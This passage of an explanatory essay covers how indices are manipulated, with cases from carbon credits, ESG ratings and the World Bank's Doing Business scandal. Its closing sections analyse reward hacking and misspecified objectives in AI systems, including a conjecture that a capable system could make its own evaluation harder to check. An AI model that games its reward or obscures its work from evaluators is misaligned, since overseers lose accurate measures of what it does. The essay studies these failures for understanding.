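Jason Steele, the chief operating officer, pleaded guilty and is cooperating with the government. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, which had itself reported the misconduct and agreed to cancel or void as many credits as it had improperly obtained. It also paid $1 million to settle with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Newcombe denied the charges through a spokesperson, as OPIS reported in *US Attorneys Unseal Criminal Fraud Charges Against Former CQC Executives*.

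A judge delayed the trial of Newcombe and Goswami in December 2024 while Newcombe underwent cancer treatment, according to Carbon Pulse's *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial* (2024). In August 2025 the next hearing was postponed to 2026, again because of his health, according to Quantum Commodity Intelligence's *Next Newcombe hearing set for 2026 due to former CEO's health* (2025). The charges against both men were still unproven then, and the law presumes them innocent.

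Faking a survey is a crime, but methods that the programmes approved may produce more false credits. If the revised surveys restored the reductions that C-Quest had anticipated, the alleged fraud roughly doubled the credits from those projects. The cookstove projects that Probst and colleagues examined received about nine times as many credits as their emission reductions justified, mostly because of approved methods. According to Down To Earth, Newcombe was on Verra's board when he proposed a new cookstove method in 2020, and the indictment alleges that he favoured it because he expected it to bring C-Quest more credits.

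### Ratings and reforms

Several firms now rate carbon credits, so buyers can get an assessment from someone other than the developer. But the raters must judge the same unobservable baselines, and they can reach very different conclusions, as they did about the Amazon project described earlier. One project, rated on different scales, doesn't show how often the firms disagree. The two academic teams' correlation of 0.4 suggests that some disagreement would remain even if every rater were competent and had nothing to gain.

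Some reforms exclude project types that are almost never additional. Verra and the Gold Standard, another large programme, now exclude wind power in most countries. A newer programme, the Global Carbon Council, still accepted it when Probst and colleagues wrote in 2024, so developers could register their wind farms there instead. An industry body, the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, has set quality benchmarks for the whole market, and governments have adopted a framework for a crediting mechanism under the Paris Agreement. The European Union has delayed a rule that would require large companies to explain the quality of the credits they use.

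Newer methods for forest projects don't let the developer choose the reference region. Verra's VM0048 and a rival standard, ART TREES, start from average deforestation across a whole jurisdiction, such as a province, over the previous five or six years. Data providers with no financial stake in the number of credits do the analysis. Swinfield and colleagues regard both changes as substantial improvements. Developers had largely stopped using the old methods by April 2026, but the new ones were not yet fully in place, according to the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*.

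The new methods still predict the future from the past. In jurisdictions without any project, actual deforestation has differed from such predictions by up to 100%. Random errors would average out if jurisdictions joined at random. But a government that expects deforestation to fall has the most to gain from joining, for the same reason that light loggers joined in California. VM0048 also lets individual projects within a jurisdiction use risk models to set their baselines, which keeps some of the old flexibility.

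Swinfield and colleagues would go further and issue credits only after comparing the project with matched land over the same period. A fall in beef prices or a severe fire season would then affect both the project and the matched land. Madhavapeddy gives the example of a project registered in 2012, whose baseline could not have accounted for fire causing 42% of the world's loss of tree cover in 2025. Some crediting methods for tree planting and forest management already compare projects with matched land afterwards. Programmes have not adopted the idea for avoided deforestation, probably in part because developers would have to raise money without knowing how many credits their projects would earn.

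It would also make credits much more expensive. Forest credits have sold for about $5 to $15, so a developer who could issue only a tenth as many would have to charge $50 to $150 to raise the same money. Madhavapeddy points out that this is still well below the $500 or so that one company charges to remove a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air and bury it.

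## How interested parties change weights, methods and data

People with a stake in an index can argue openly for weights that suit them, and anyone with the indicators and a spreadsheet can check what those weights would do. A change of method is harder to see, especially if the index builder also applies it to old scores. Choosing a favourable method can also be within the rules, as when a carbon developer picks the approved method with the highest baseline. Faking a survey is fraud, but the altered data may look exactly like real data.

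### How far weights alone can carry a contestant

Governments with different priorities rarely agree on common weights. Cherchye, Moesen and colleagues (2006), in *Creating composite indicators with DEA and robustness analysis*, get round this by giving each country the weights that flatter it most. A country that still scores badly can't blame the weights. They call this "benefit of the doubt" weighting, and for country j the calculation is:

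score of j = the largest possible Σ wᵢyᵢⱼ

subject to Σ wᵢyᵢₖ ≤ 1 for every country k, and every wᵢ ≥ 0

Here yᵢⱼ is country j's value on indicator i. This is a linear programme, meaning that both the quantity to maximise and the limits are weighted sums, and a computer can solve it quickly. A score of 1 means that under some set of weights no other country scores higher than j. A score of 0.8 means that even under the weights that give j its highest score, another country scores 1.

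In the funder's choice, A and B both score 1, A by putting all the weight on health and B by putting it all on income. The programme with 0.4 on health and 0.3 on income, which loses to both at every weight, scores 0.56 at best. A compromise programme with 0.6 on health and 0.55 on income beats A if the weight on health is below a third and beats B if it is above 0.6, so it never beats both at once, and its best score is 0.93. Someone who wants the compromise to win can't achieve this by changing the weights, but can by switching to the Rawlsian formula, which counts only each programme's lowest score and ranks the compromise first.

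The method therefore gives an upper bound on what a manipulator could gain by choosing the weights, although Cherchye and his co-authors designed it to win countries' acceptance. They applied it to 23 countries in the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations index with eight indicators. With no limits on the weights, eight countries scored 1. One of them was Singapore, which drew 85% of its score from exports of high and medium technology.

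Few people would accept such a lopsided index. The researchers had also asked 21 people to divide a budget of points among the indicators. No two of them gave the same answer, and none chose equal weights, which the United Nations used. In a stricter calculation, each indicator's share of a country's score had to stay between the lowest and highest shares that anyone on the panel had proposed:

| Country | Free weights | Weights within the panel's limits |
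|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| South Korea | 1.000 | 0.625 |
| Slovenia | 0.684 | 0.553 |
| Italy | 0.822 | 0.204 |
| Singapore | 1.000 | 0.143 |

Singapore went from joint first to last under the panel's limits, which required patents to supply at least 5% of every country's score. A country with few patents couldn't make up for them with other indicators. Finland, Sweden and the United States stayed at the top when Cherchye and colleagues varied which panel members counted and how the index treated telephones and electricity, but South Korea's score mostly ranged from 0.28 to 0.63.

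Even these limits probably overstate what a manipulator could achieve, because they allow each country its own weights. Someone lobbying for a country would normally have to persuade the index builder to adopt one set of weights for all countries, which would help some of its rivals too.

### The World Bank's Doing Business index

Doing Business was an annual World Bank ranking of about 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. In June 2020 people inside the Bank reported irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. The Bank made this public in August in its *Doing Business data irregularities statement* (2020), and later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), is based on a review of 80,000 documents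 and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees.

In 2017 the Bank was negotiating an increase in its capital with member governments, including China's. Chinese officials had complained repeatedly that their country's ranking of 78th didn't reflect its reforms. Although China's score had risen, the draft of the 2018 edition ranked it 85th, because countries close to it in the ranking had improved more.

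Officials first looked for a change of method. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked what would happen if China's figures included Hong Kong, which ranked fifth on its own. This would have moved China up to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled it out for political reasons. She then asked for a simulation that used the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of a weighted average of the two cities. That would have helped China but also raised other countries in the ranking.

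A small group of the index's managers then searched the data for entries that they could change without affecting other countries and that experts could reasonably dispute. One entry concerned a Chinese law on secured lending, for which the team had originally withheld some points. Changes to three entries raised China's score by nearly a point and returned the country to 78th place.

The episode shows why someone who wants to help one country may prefer altering its data to changing the method, which applies to every country. An altered entry can change that country's score alone. The countries' scores were so close together that a difference of less than a point was enough to move a country seven places.

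The changes to the 2020 edition mostly affected its list of most-improved countries. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index, was by then a director in the department that produced it. According to the investigators, he told staff to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. Staff checked Jordan's data and found them correct, so they raised Saudi Arabia's score instead.

| Edition and country | What staff altered | Effect |
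|---|---|---|
| 2018, China | Entries on starting a business, legal rights and paying taxes | Rank of 78 instead of 85 |
| 2020, Saudi Arabia | A point added for the treatment of debts, and less time to comply with value added tax | Moved ahead of Jordan among top improvers |
| 2020, United Arab Emirates | Less time to comply with value added tax, to match Saudi Arabia | No change in rank |
| 2020, Azerbaijan | Three reforms not counted | Score down by nearly two points, and off the list of top improvers |

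Djankov also brought forward a new way of scoring the protection of minority investors after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The change also lowered many other countries' scores. Staff said the Bank normally consulted governments and introduced such changes in a later edition, but none of them could produce a written rule requiring this.

The Bank also had a financial interest in the results. Saudi Arabia had bought advisory services from it, some on subjects the index measured, and Djankov had predicted in a speech there in January 2019 that the country's results would improve. Machen and colleagues warn that such contracts can look like payment for a better rank.

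Those accused disputed much of this account. Kim said his staff might have mistaken his wish to be kept informed for an instruction, and the investigators found no proof that he had ordered illegitimate changes. Georgieva denied asking Djankov to work on the 2018 edition. She was head of the International Monetary Fund when the investigation came out, and said she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations", according to *World Bank kills business climate report after ethics probe* (2021). The Fund's board reviewed the matter that October, decided that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly, and kept her in post.

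Djankov denied revising the 2018 edition and said he didn't remember an email in which he approved the changes to China's data. The investigators believed other staff, whose account matched the emails and building entry records. Djankov said the pressure over Saudi Arabia came from two senior officials in the Bank's Middle East department, who denied it. He defended the treatment of Azerbaijan as correct because he doubted that its reforms were real.

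WilmerHale did not examine whether the altered entries were less accurate than the originals. The Bank's reviews had already covered the data, and the World Bank (2020) had announced corrections that December. Experts disagreed about the Chinese law, so an honest analyst might have given it the higher score. The change was improper because managers chose it for its effect on China's rank.

An earlier dispute, over Chile, concerned changes of method rather than altered data. In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, told the *Wall Street Journal* that such changes had unfairly lowered Chile's rank under its left-wing president, Michelle Bachelet, and he apologised to the country. He soon withdrew any suggestion of political manipulation and left the Bank. Researchers at the Center for Global Development, a think tank, recalculated the rankings with a constant method and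 found that most of the decline, for which Chile's government had been blamed, disappeared. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, Romer says later events proved him right to worry about how easily people could manipulate the rankings.

The World Bank ended the index on 16 September 2021 (*Statement on release of investigation into data irregularities in Doing Business*, 2021). Its successor, Business Ready, began in October 2024 with 50 economies. It covers ten topics, such as starting a business, taxation and insolvency, and scores each on three aspects: the regulations, the public services that support them and how well both work in practice. The Bank collects the information from experts and from surveys of companies, and publishes the detailed data and scoring rules so that outsiders can repeat the calculation. It gives scores for each topic and each of the three aspects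 but no overall ranking. A government therefore has no single rank to lobby over, although a newspaper can still make one by averaging the scores.

### Scores that change after the fact

Investors often test a strategy on past data, which only makes sense if the old ratings are the ones investors could have seen at the time. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, compared copies of Refinitiv's ESG scores downloaded at different times. All the copies covered 2011 to 2017, so the scores should have matched.

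In April 2020, Refinitiv changed its scoring method and applied the new one to past years. It gave each industry its own weights and scored an unanswered yes-or-no question as 0 instead of 0.5. Between September 2018 and September 2020, the median score fell by 18% and the median environmental score by 44%. Only 70% of the entries in the top tenth of the old scores were also in the top tenth of the new ones.

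The new scores also made responsible investing look more profitable. In the original data, companies with higher environmental and social scores did not go on to earn significantly higher returns. In the rewritten data, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with returns 0.94 percentage points higher per year. Companies whose shares had done well in a given year also tended to have their scores for that year revised upwards relative to other companies' scores.

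Refinitiv sells its scores to investors, who like scores that predict returns, so the researchers think its incentives plausibly explain the pattern. The data don't show intent. If successful companies also disclosed more, for example, the new rule on unanswered questions would have favoured them without anyone planning it. Either way, an investor who tested a strategy on the new scores would have seen a profit that nobody could have earned with the old ones.

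The researchers also found changes that Refinitiv had not announced. Between 9 February and 23 March 2021, 86% of the historical scores changed, although only 6% of companies had any change in their underlying data. These changes were small, and at least 98% of the entries in each top group stayed there. Some may have been automatic, because Refinitiv ranks companies against their peers and correcting one company's data can shift the scores of others.

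Revisions to the underlying data between November 2019 and February 2021 raised the total direct carbon emissions recorded for the sampled companies over those seven years by 27%, from 24.4 to 31.0 billion tonnes.

In Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?*, Refinitiv called the claim that it had made changes secretly "patently false". It pointed to its April 2020 press release and said that many clients had helped to design the new method. That answers the charge of secrecy about the 2020 change, which the study itself describes as announced, but it doesn't explain the changes in early 2021. In March 2020 Refinitiv had also told users that it would stop changing scores once they were about three years old. It later raised that age to five years, and in January 2021 it began selling a record of the scores as they had stood at each date, as an additional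 subscription.

### Raters' clients and owners

Companies pay for their own credit ratings, whereas most of the money for ESG ratings comes from investors. In 2019 the credit raters Moody's and S&P bought the ESG raters Vigeo Eiris and RobecoSAM's ratings arm, so ESG analysts were then rating their new owners' customers. Li, Lou and Zhang (2024), in *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, used more than 25,000 ratings to compare these customers with other companies before and after the purchases. They used ratings from Refinitiv, MSCI and Sustainalytics as a benchmark to account for real changes in the companies.

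After the purchases, customers' ratings rose by about 17% of a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, that would lift a company from the middle of the ranking to about the 57th percentile. The increase was larger for companies that did more business with the parent and smaller for those that disclosed more about their ESG record.

Li and colleagues found that the ratings became worse at predicting ESG news. This is evidence against an innocent explanation, that the credit analysts passed on useful knowledge about their customers, because such knowledge should have improved the predictions. The researchers do not establish whether analysts used their discretion within the existing methods or the agencies changed the methods.

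Shared owners seem to have a similar effect. Tang, Yan and Yao (2025), in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, found that an agency rates a company higher when the two have a large shareholder in common. When a change in the agency's ownership creates such a link, that agency raises the company's rating and other agencies don't. Part of the increase comes from favourable but unimportant information that reaches the agency through the shared owner. Companies that had high ratings and a shared owner often later performed worse on ESG matters.

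These biases are small compared with the ordinary disagreement among raters, so they are hard to spot. When an agency gives a customer a generous rating, that company looks much like any other on which the agencies disagree.

### What the new rules require

The EU's law on ESG ratings, *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), took effect in July 2026. It regulates how agencies work and what they disclose but doesn't give them a common method. It aims for ratings that are independent and "comparable where possible". Agencies must publish an overview of their methods and of any changes to them. They must also protect their ratings from political and economic influence, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Transparency and integrity of Environmental, Social and Governance (ESG) rating activities*. A rated company can ask to see the data behind its rating and point out factual errors,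 but it may not influence the method or the result.

According to the same summary, agencies will give separate environmental, social and governance ratings instead of one combined rating. Investors could then choose their own weights for the three ratings, though agencies would still choose the weights within each.

More detailed rules on disclosure, and on separating ESG ratings from an agency's other business, followed on 28 July, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026). Separation may not remove the bias Li and her co-authors found, because the ESG raters they studied already belonged to separate subsidiaries. Its effect depends on whether the parent company's interests still influence the analysts.

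Supervision of ESG rating agencies has barely begun. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises them in the EU, and larger agencies already in the market had until 2 November 2026 to apply for authorisation, according to its guide *ESG Rating Providers*. The law gives ESMA up to 25 working days to check that an application is complete and then at least 90 to decide, so some decisions may not come until spring 2027. Agencies that gave notice in time can keep operating meanwhile, and small ones can follow lighter rules for three years. Britain published final rules on 3 November 2026 and will require authorisation from 29 June 2028, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA brings ESG ratings providers under scope for first time* (2026).

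Refinitiv now belongs to the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG). In its *Methodology Review and Change Management Policy Statement* (2026), LSEG promises to publish the reasons for any material change of method, the date it takes effect and, where appropriate, its expected effect on scores. It will record other changes internally and include them in later public documents where appropriate. LSEG decides case by case which changes are material. A revision like the one in April 2020 would surely be material. Small changes to most scores, like those of early 2021, might not be, and an outsider without an old copy of the data would have trouble noticing them.

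### Which act is most common

Choices and changes of method appear most often in the documented cases. They account for much of the excess in forest carbon credits, the revision of Refinitiv's past scores and probably most of Chile's fall in Doing Business. Changing a method is legal, usually has some technical justification and can move thousands of scores at once. Such choices and changes may not be the most common overall, because falsified data tend to stay hidden until an insider reports them, as happened at the World Bank. Open disputes over weights are common too, but the critics of the HDI had no country to promote, and GiveWell published its weights itself.

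## What happens when an optimiser is given a flawed index

An investor who uses an ESG rating picks from companies that already exist. A system told to maximise an index can also change the world to raise the score, so it may reach outcomes that the index's designers never had in mind. If the index badly overrates one of those outcomes, the system will tend to choose it.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls two switches at a railway junction. People value letting both trains go straight at 0.9. Diverting one train is worth 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which train, and diverting both causes a crash, which is worth 0. Suppose an index values the first three outcomes correctly but scores the crash at 1. Someone who used it to compare only those three outcomes would never notice the mistake, but a system that maximised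 it would crash the trains.

Most errors are less dramatic, but the error in the top-scoring option tends to grow as the search widens. Suppose an index and true welfare both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.54, the average correlation between two ESG ratings. The top scorer among ten options will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on the index and 0.83 above it in true welfare. For the top scorer among 1,000 options, the figures are 3.24 and 1.75. The wider search finds a better option, but the index overstates its welfare by about 1.5 standard deviations instead of 0.7. If a few errors are much larger than a bell curve allows, as at the junction, the wider search can find a worse option.

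Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once someone rewards people or machines for raising it. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* cites two papers from 1975 for it, including one by the economist Charles Goodhart. The law doesn't predict how much people lose or whether they end up worse off than before. Both depend on the index's flaws and on which trade-offs are possible.

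### A worked example

In this example, true welfare is 2a + b, where a and b are two attributes such as health and income. The table shows what a perfect optimiser would do on two Pareto frontiers. On the curve a² + b² = 1, each further gain in one attribute requires giving up more of the other. On the line a + b = 1, the amount given up stays the same.

| Frontier | What the system maximises | a | b | True welfare | Share of attainable welfare lost |
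|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 2a + b (correct) | 0.89 | 0.45 | 2.24 | 0% |
| Curve | a + 2b (wrong weights) | 0.45 | 0.89 | 1.79 | 20% |
| Curve | b (a left out) | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 55% |
| Line | 2a + b (correct) | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 0% |
| Line | a + 2b (wrong weights) | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Line | b (a left out) | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 50% |

If we draw each pair of weights as an arrow, the loss on the curve depends only on the angle θ between the true weights and those in the index:

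share of welfare lost = 1 − cos θ

Small errors therefore cost little. Equal weights on a and b lose about 5%, and weights that are 10 degrees off lose 1.5%.

On the line, the system puts everything into whichever attribute has the larger weight. An index of 1.1a + b gives a only slightly more than half its true weight relative to b, but no welfare is lost because the system still chooses a. With 0.9a + b, the system switches to b and welfare falls by half. The funder's choice between programmes A and B switched in the same way at a health weight of 3/7. Real budgets probably involve both kinds of choice, with diminishing returns within each programme and all-or-nothing decisions between programmes.

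Optimising an index can lose this much welfare even if the index tracked welfare closely in past data. The average correlation between indicators in the 2009 Human Development Index was 0.74. If a and b had that correlation across countries and equal variance, a + 2b would correlate with true welfare at 0.97, and b alone at 0.88. A statistician would probably approve both as proxies, but a system that has reached the frontier can raise b only by giving up some of a.

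Correct weights aren't enough if the score can rise without any real improvement. Suppose the system can also put effort into reporting, r, which does nobody any good. The budget is a + b + r = 1, and the score is 2a + b + kr. If k is above 2, a unit of effort raises the score more when it goes into reporting than into real work, so all the effort goes into reporting and welfare is zero. With the curved budget a² + b² + r² = 1, the system still does some real work, and at k = 3 welfare is 40% below its maximum.

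These percentages compare each outcome with the best attainable one, so a loss doesn't have to mean that anyone is harmed. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes comparing outcomes instead with a baseline, the value people would get if nobody deployed the system. If the baseline were 1.5, maximising the flawed index a + 2b on the curve would still raise welfare to 1.79, while maximising b alone would cut it to 1. The paper measures how catastrophic such a fall is as a fraction of the gap between the baseline and the value of a world unrelated to human preferences. If that world were worth 0, the fall from 1.5 to 1 would be a third of the gap.

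### Attributes the index leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a system that maximises an index covering only some of the attributes people care about, where all the attributes compete for limited resources. They prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute the index omits will be at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the system could still raise its score by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise one in the index.

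Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. True utility is highest when each attribute is 5, for a total of 20. But the designers reward only revenue and engagement because they find the other two hard to measure. If diversity and wellbeing can't fall below zero, a system that weights revenue and engagement equally ends with about 7.07 on each, for a total of 14.1, 29% below the best. In their simulation, true utility rose at first and later fell below its starting level, whichever two attributes were rewarded. A short trial of such a system could therefore look like a success.

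They also show that the losses have no limit under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Optimising any fixed index that omits something will then eventually drive welfare below any given level.

Neth objects that this second result doesn't show that maximising a proxy makes people worse off in any particular case. In his example, welfare is x + y and resources limit the system to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. A system that maximises x raises it to about 4.25 and reduces y to zero. People who started with 3 of each lose, since their total falls from 6 to about 4.25, but people who started with 2 of each gain slightly from their total of 4, because y can't fall below zero. Neth also notes that the theorem's conditions exclude any measure of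 welfare with a lowest possible value, although maximising a proxy can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Leaving something out of an index can also be harmless. In the worked example, the best point on the line would also score highest on an index that counted only *a*.

The result about omitted attributes probably matters more for social indices than the possibility of unlimited losses, because most of their indicators have a floor, such as a vaccination rate of zero. Only ten of the 64 categories that Berg and colleagues identified appear in all six ESG agencies' ratings. A system that maximised one agency's rating would have a reason to cut spending on anything that only the other agencies assess.

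### The right attributes with the wrong weights

Adding the missing attributes doesn't fully solve the problem. Cross and colleagues consider an index that rises with every attribute people care about and is wrong only about how to trade one against another. Assuming that the attainable outcomes lie within some limits, they show in Theorem 6.1 that optimising some index of this kind will bring welfare down to a given level, or lower, if and only if some point on the Pareto frontier has welfare that low.

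An index that rewards every attribute leads a strong optimiser to the frontier, since anywhere else it could raise one attribute without lowering any other. For every point on the frontier, there is an index that peaks there. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant whose AI system optimises for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. An index can rise with both and still be highest where the system serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is as low as it can go.

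On the curve in the worked example, welfare is 2 at the end where b is zero, peaks at 2.24 and falls to 1 at the end where a is zero. Optimising an index that includes both attributes can therefore reduce welfare to 1, the same result as omitting a, but no lower. Welfare can't reach zero because the point where both attributes are zero isn't on the frontier. An index with every attribute can lead to the worst attainable state only if that state is on the frontier, which Cross and colleagues consider possible but not very natural. Including every attribute provides some protection, but how much depends on the worst point on the frontier.

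The theorem proves that harmful indices exist, but Cross and colleagues say it doesn't show that they are likely. To estimate a probability, we would need to know how people or training processes arrive at their weights. For illustration, suppose the arrow for the index's weights on the curve is equally likely to point anywhere between all weight on a and all weight on b. The loss would then average about 15% and exceed 20% about three times in ten. A builder who knows roughly how much each attribute matters should do better, while one who chooses weights to suit a client could do worse.

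Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, reaches a related result about language models, which developers often train on human feedback that combines criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness into one score. If users later weight those criteria differently, Gans shows, sufficiently strong training on the original weights loses value by the users' standards unless the same output is best under both sets of weights. The line in the worked example meets this condition, since 1.1a + b and 2a + b lead to the same choice.

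### Errors in measurement

The protection in Theorem 6.1 holds only if the system scores the real level of each attribute. Cross and colleagues also consider an index that agrees with true welfare to within a small tolerance in nearly all possible states. However small the tolerance and the share of exceptions, some index that meets this standard will lead a strong enough optimiser to the worst possible state. They build one by adding a narrow spike to true welfare at that state. They call this index unnatural and expect the most natural indices that meet a strict standard to match what people want. As with Theorem 6.1, the result doesn't show how likely a harmful index is.

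Plants were paid according to how much SF6 they destroyed. An auditor who looked only at normally run plants would have found little wrong with this measure, but it failed once operators made extra gas in order to destroy it.

A measure can also consistently reward something irrelevant. Gans models a score that is a weighted average of real quality and a spurious feature, and shows that stronger training can amplify the spurious part. Suppose a model is equally likely to write either of two reports, one sound but plain and the other polished but wrong. If real quality has 40% of the weight and polish 60%, the sound report scores 0.4 and the polished one 0.6. In Gans's model, mild training raises the chance of the polished report from 50% to 55%, and training ten times as strong raises it to 88%. A small difference in score can therefore become a large difference in behaviour. If the weights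 were swapped, the same training would favour the sound report just as heavily.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) identifies conditions under which a highly capable system with a fixed goal defined by outcomes will cause a catastrophe, unless the goal contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. The paper relaxes this assumption by grouping equally good outcomes, but knowing the value of one group still reveals nothing about the value of another.

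This worry seems too pessimistic for the attributes an index covers. Two outcomes with nearly the same health and income are probably about equally good, so a builder doesn't have to specify each outcome separately. The worry is more serious for anything the index leaves out.

### Multitask incentives

Economists studied these problems in employees long before anyone applied them to AI. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer rewards tasks that are easy to measure, workers take effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. For instance, a teacher paid by test results may spend less time encouraging curiosity. An employer may therefore do better to offer weaker incentives, even for the tasks it can measure well.

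Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI. Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Their AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, and behaves as if each had the following weight:

measured dimension: λr + (1 − λ)w

unmeasured dimension: (1 − λ)w

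Here w is the true weight and r is the evaluator's weight. λ measures how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, rather than goals it has absorbed from its designers. If λ is above zero and the evaluation omits at least one dimension, the system falls short of the best attainable result and tends to put too little effort into the unmeasured dimensions.

The curve in the worked example is a case of this model in which output is the square root of effort. Suppose the evaluator sees only b and gives it the correct weight of 1. If the evaluation alone drives behaviour, the system ignores a and loses 55% of attainable welfare. The loss falls to 25% at λ = 0.8 and 5% at λ = 0.5. A system that partly shares its designers' goals can therefore lose much less welfare than one driven by the evaluation alone.

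Wang and Huang's distortion index divides the effective weight on each dimension by its true weight. Developers can often inspect the model that assigns rewards, so they could calculate the index before deployment, which an employer usually can't do for a human worker. The index helps identify dimensions that a system will neglect relative to the ideal. But a higher value doesn't necessarily mean more effort when the true weights differ, although Wang and Huang say that it does. If the true weights are 2 and 1 and the effective weights are 2 and 1.5, the second dimension has the higher distortion but still gets less effort.

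A composite index can work even though it is a single number. A system that maximises 2a + b, for example, reaches the best point on either frontier. This contradicts their further claim that a single overall score covers only one dimension, however much information the evaluator used to produce it. The difficulty is finding the right index, and a single score does make it harder to see which attribute is going wrong.

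Wang and Huang's other main result concerns AI agents that use tools. Each pair of tools can interact, so the number of things that can go wrong grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair matters, ten tools create 55 dimensions of quality and twenty create 210. An evaluator who can check five dimensions per tool would cover 91% of them with ten tools and 48% with twenty. Wang and Huang propose testing this by giving the same model more tools and measuring quality on dimensions the evaluation leaves out, but report no such experiment.

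How much an unmeasured task suffers also depends on whether effort on the measured tasks makes it harder or easier. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) calls tasks substitutes in the first case and complements in the second. A clinic that vaccinates more children may find it easier to treat them for other illnesses, so rewarding vaccination alone could improve both. Wang and Huang accept that complements reduce the distortion, but they expect some to remain.

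The classic models usually assume that every task benefits the employer to some degree. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) instead models contests in which people choose between two kinds of effort, only one of which benefits the organiser. This is closer to diverting effort to reporting, which raises the score but does nobody any good, than to diverting it from b to a, which still produces something people want.

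Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable system would go further and make its own evaluation less accurate, for example by producing work that is harder to check. They offer only a partial proof. If the conjecture is right, making the system more capable could leave people worse off until they improve the evaluation.

### Experiments with flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran one of the early systematic tests of how different flaws in a reward affect a system's behaviour. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, in simulations of road traffic, a COVID outbreak, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained systems on them, then scored the results with the reward they had defined as true. They also varied how capable the systems were,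 mainly by changing model size.

In five of the nine cases, true reward fell as the models grew. The table uses Pan and colleagues' own names for the types of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Harmful | Not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Too small a penalty for acceleration, for health costs and for jerky movement in the game |
| Ontological | Average speed in place of commuting time; political cost ignored; health risk in place of cost | A penalty for shooting in the game |
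| Scope | Speed monitored only near a junction | None |

In one traffic simulation, the true goal included short commutes, but the system earned rewards for high average speed. Smaller models let cars join the motorway from a slip road, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger models blocked those cars from joining. Average speed rose because most cars were already on the motorway and no longer had to slow down, but the people on the slip road were stuck there.

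In the COVID simulation, the system chose among five levels of restrictions. The flawed reward included health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger models tightened restrictions before many people were visibly ill, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as harmful because early restrictions might cause unrest.

That judgement depends on how much political cost should matter. The glucose case is even more open to dispute. Larger models reduced patients' risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues took a poorer patient's view and defined true reward as low expected cost. At their prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, and the extra insulin still cost more than the visits it prevented. Someone who put health first would call the supposedly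 flawed reward the right one. So whether a reward is flawed can depend on the same value judgements that divide the builders of social indices.

Only one of the four misweightings did harm, while three of the four ontological flaws and the single scope flaw did. This resembles the ESG results, in which weights explain little of the disagreement, but the resemblance is weak evidence. If the type of flaw made no difference, misweightings would still do this little harm about one time in six. Pan and colleagues also chose the size of each weighting error. On a straight frontier, a small error does nothing and a larger one can lose half the welfare, so the three harmless misweightings may have been too small to matter.

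The two papers' categories also match only in part. Pan and colleagues' "misweighting" means the same as Berg and colleagues' "weight divergence". But Pan and colleagues use "scope" for measuring something over too small an area or too short a time, which Berg and colleagues would probably call a difference in measurement. Pan and colleagues call ignoring political cost "ontological", while Berg and colleagues would call it a difference in scope.

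The count for misweighting may also be too low. The paper's summary table lists the misweighted Atari reward as harmless, but according to the text, longer training on it reduced true reward after an initial rise. The table may reflect only the effect of model size. If we count this case as harmful, misweighting did harm in two cases out of four, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about 40% of the time. The experiment shows that all three types of flaw can do harm, but not which type is most dangerous.

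In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped suddenly because models above a certain size adopted a different strategy, so testing a less capable system would have given little warning. The flawed and true rewards were also positively correlated in most cases, even when optimising the flawed one did harm. The worked example shows how an index can match welfare closely in past data and still lead to a poor choice.

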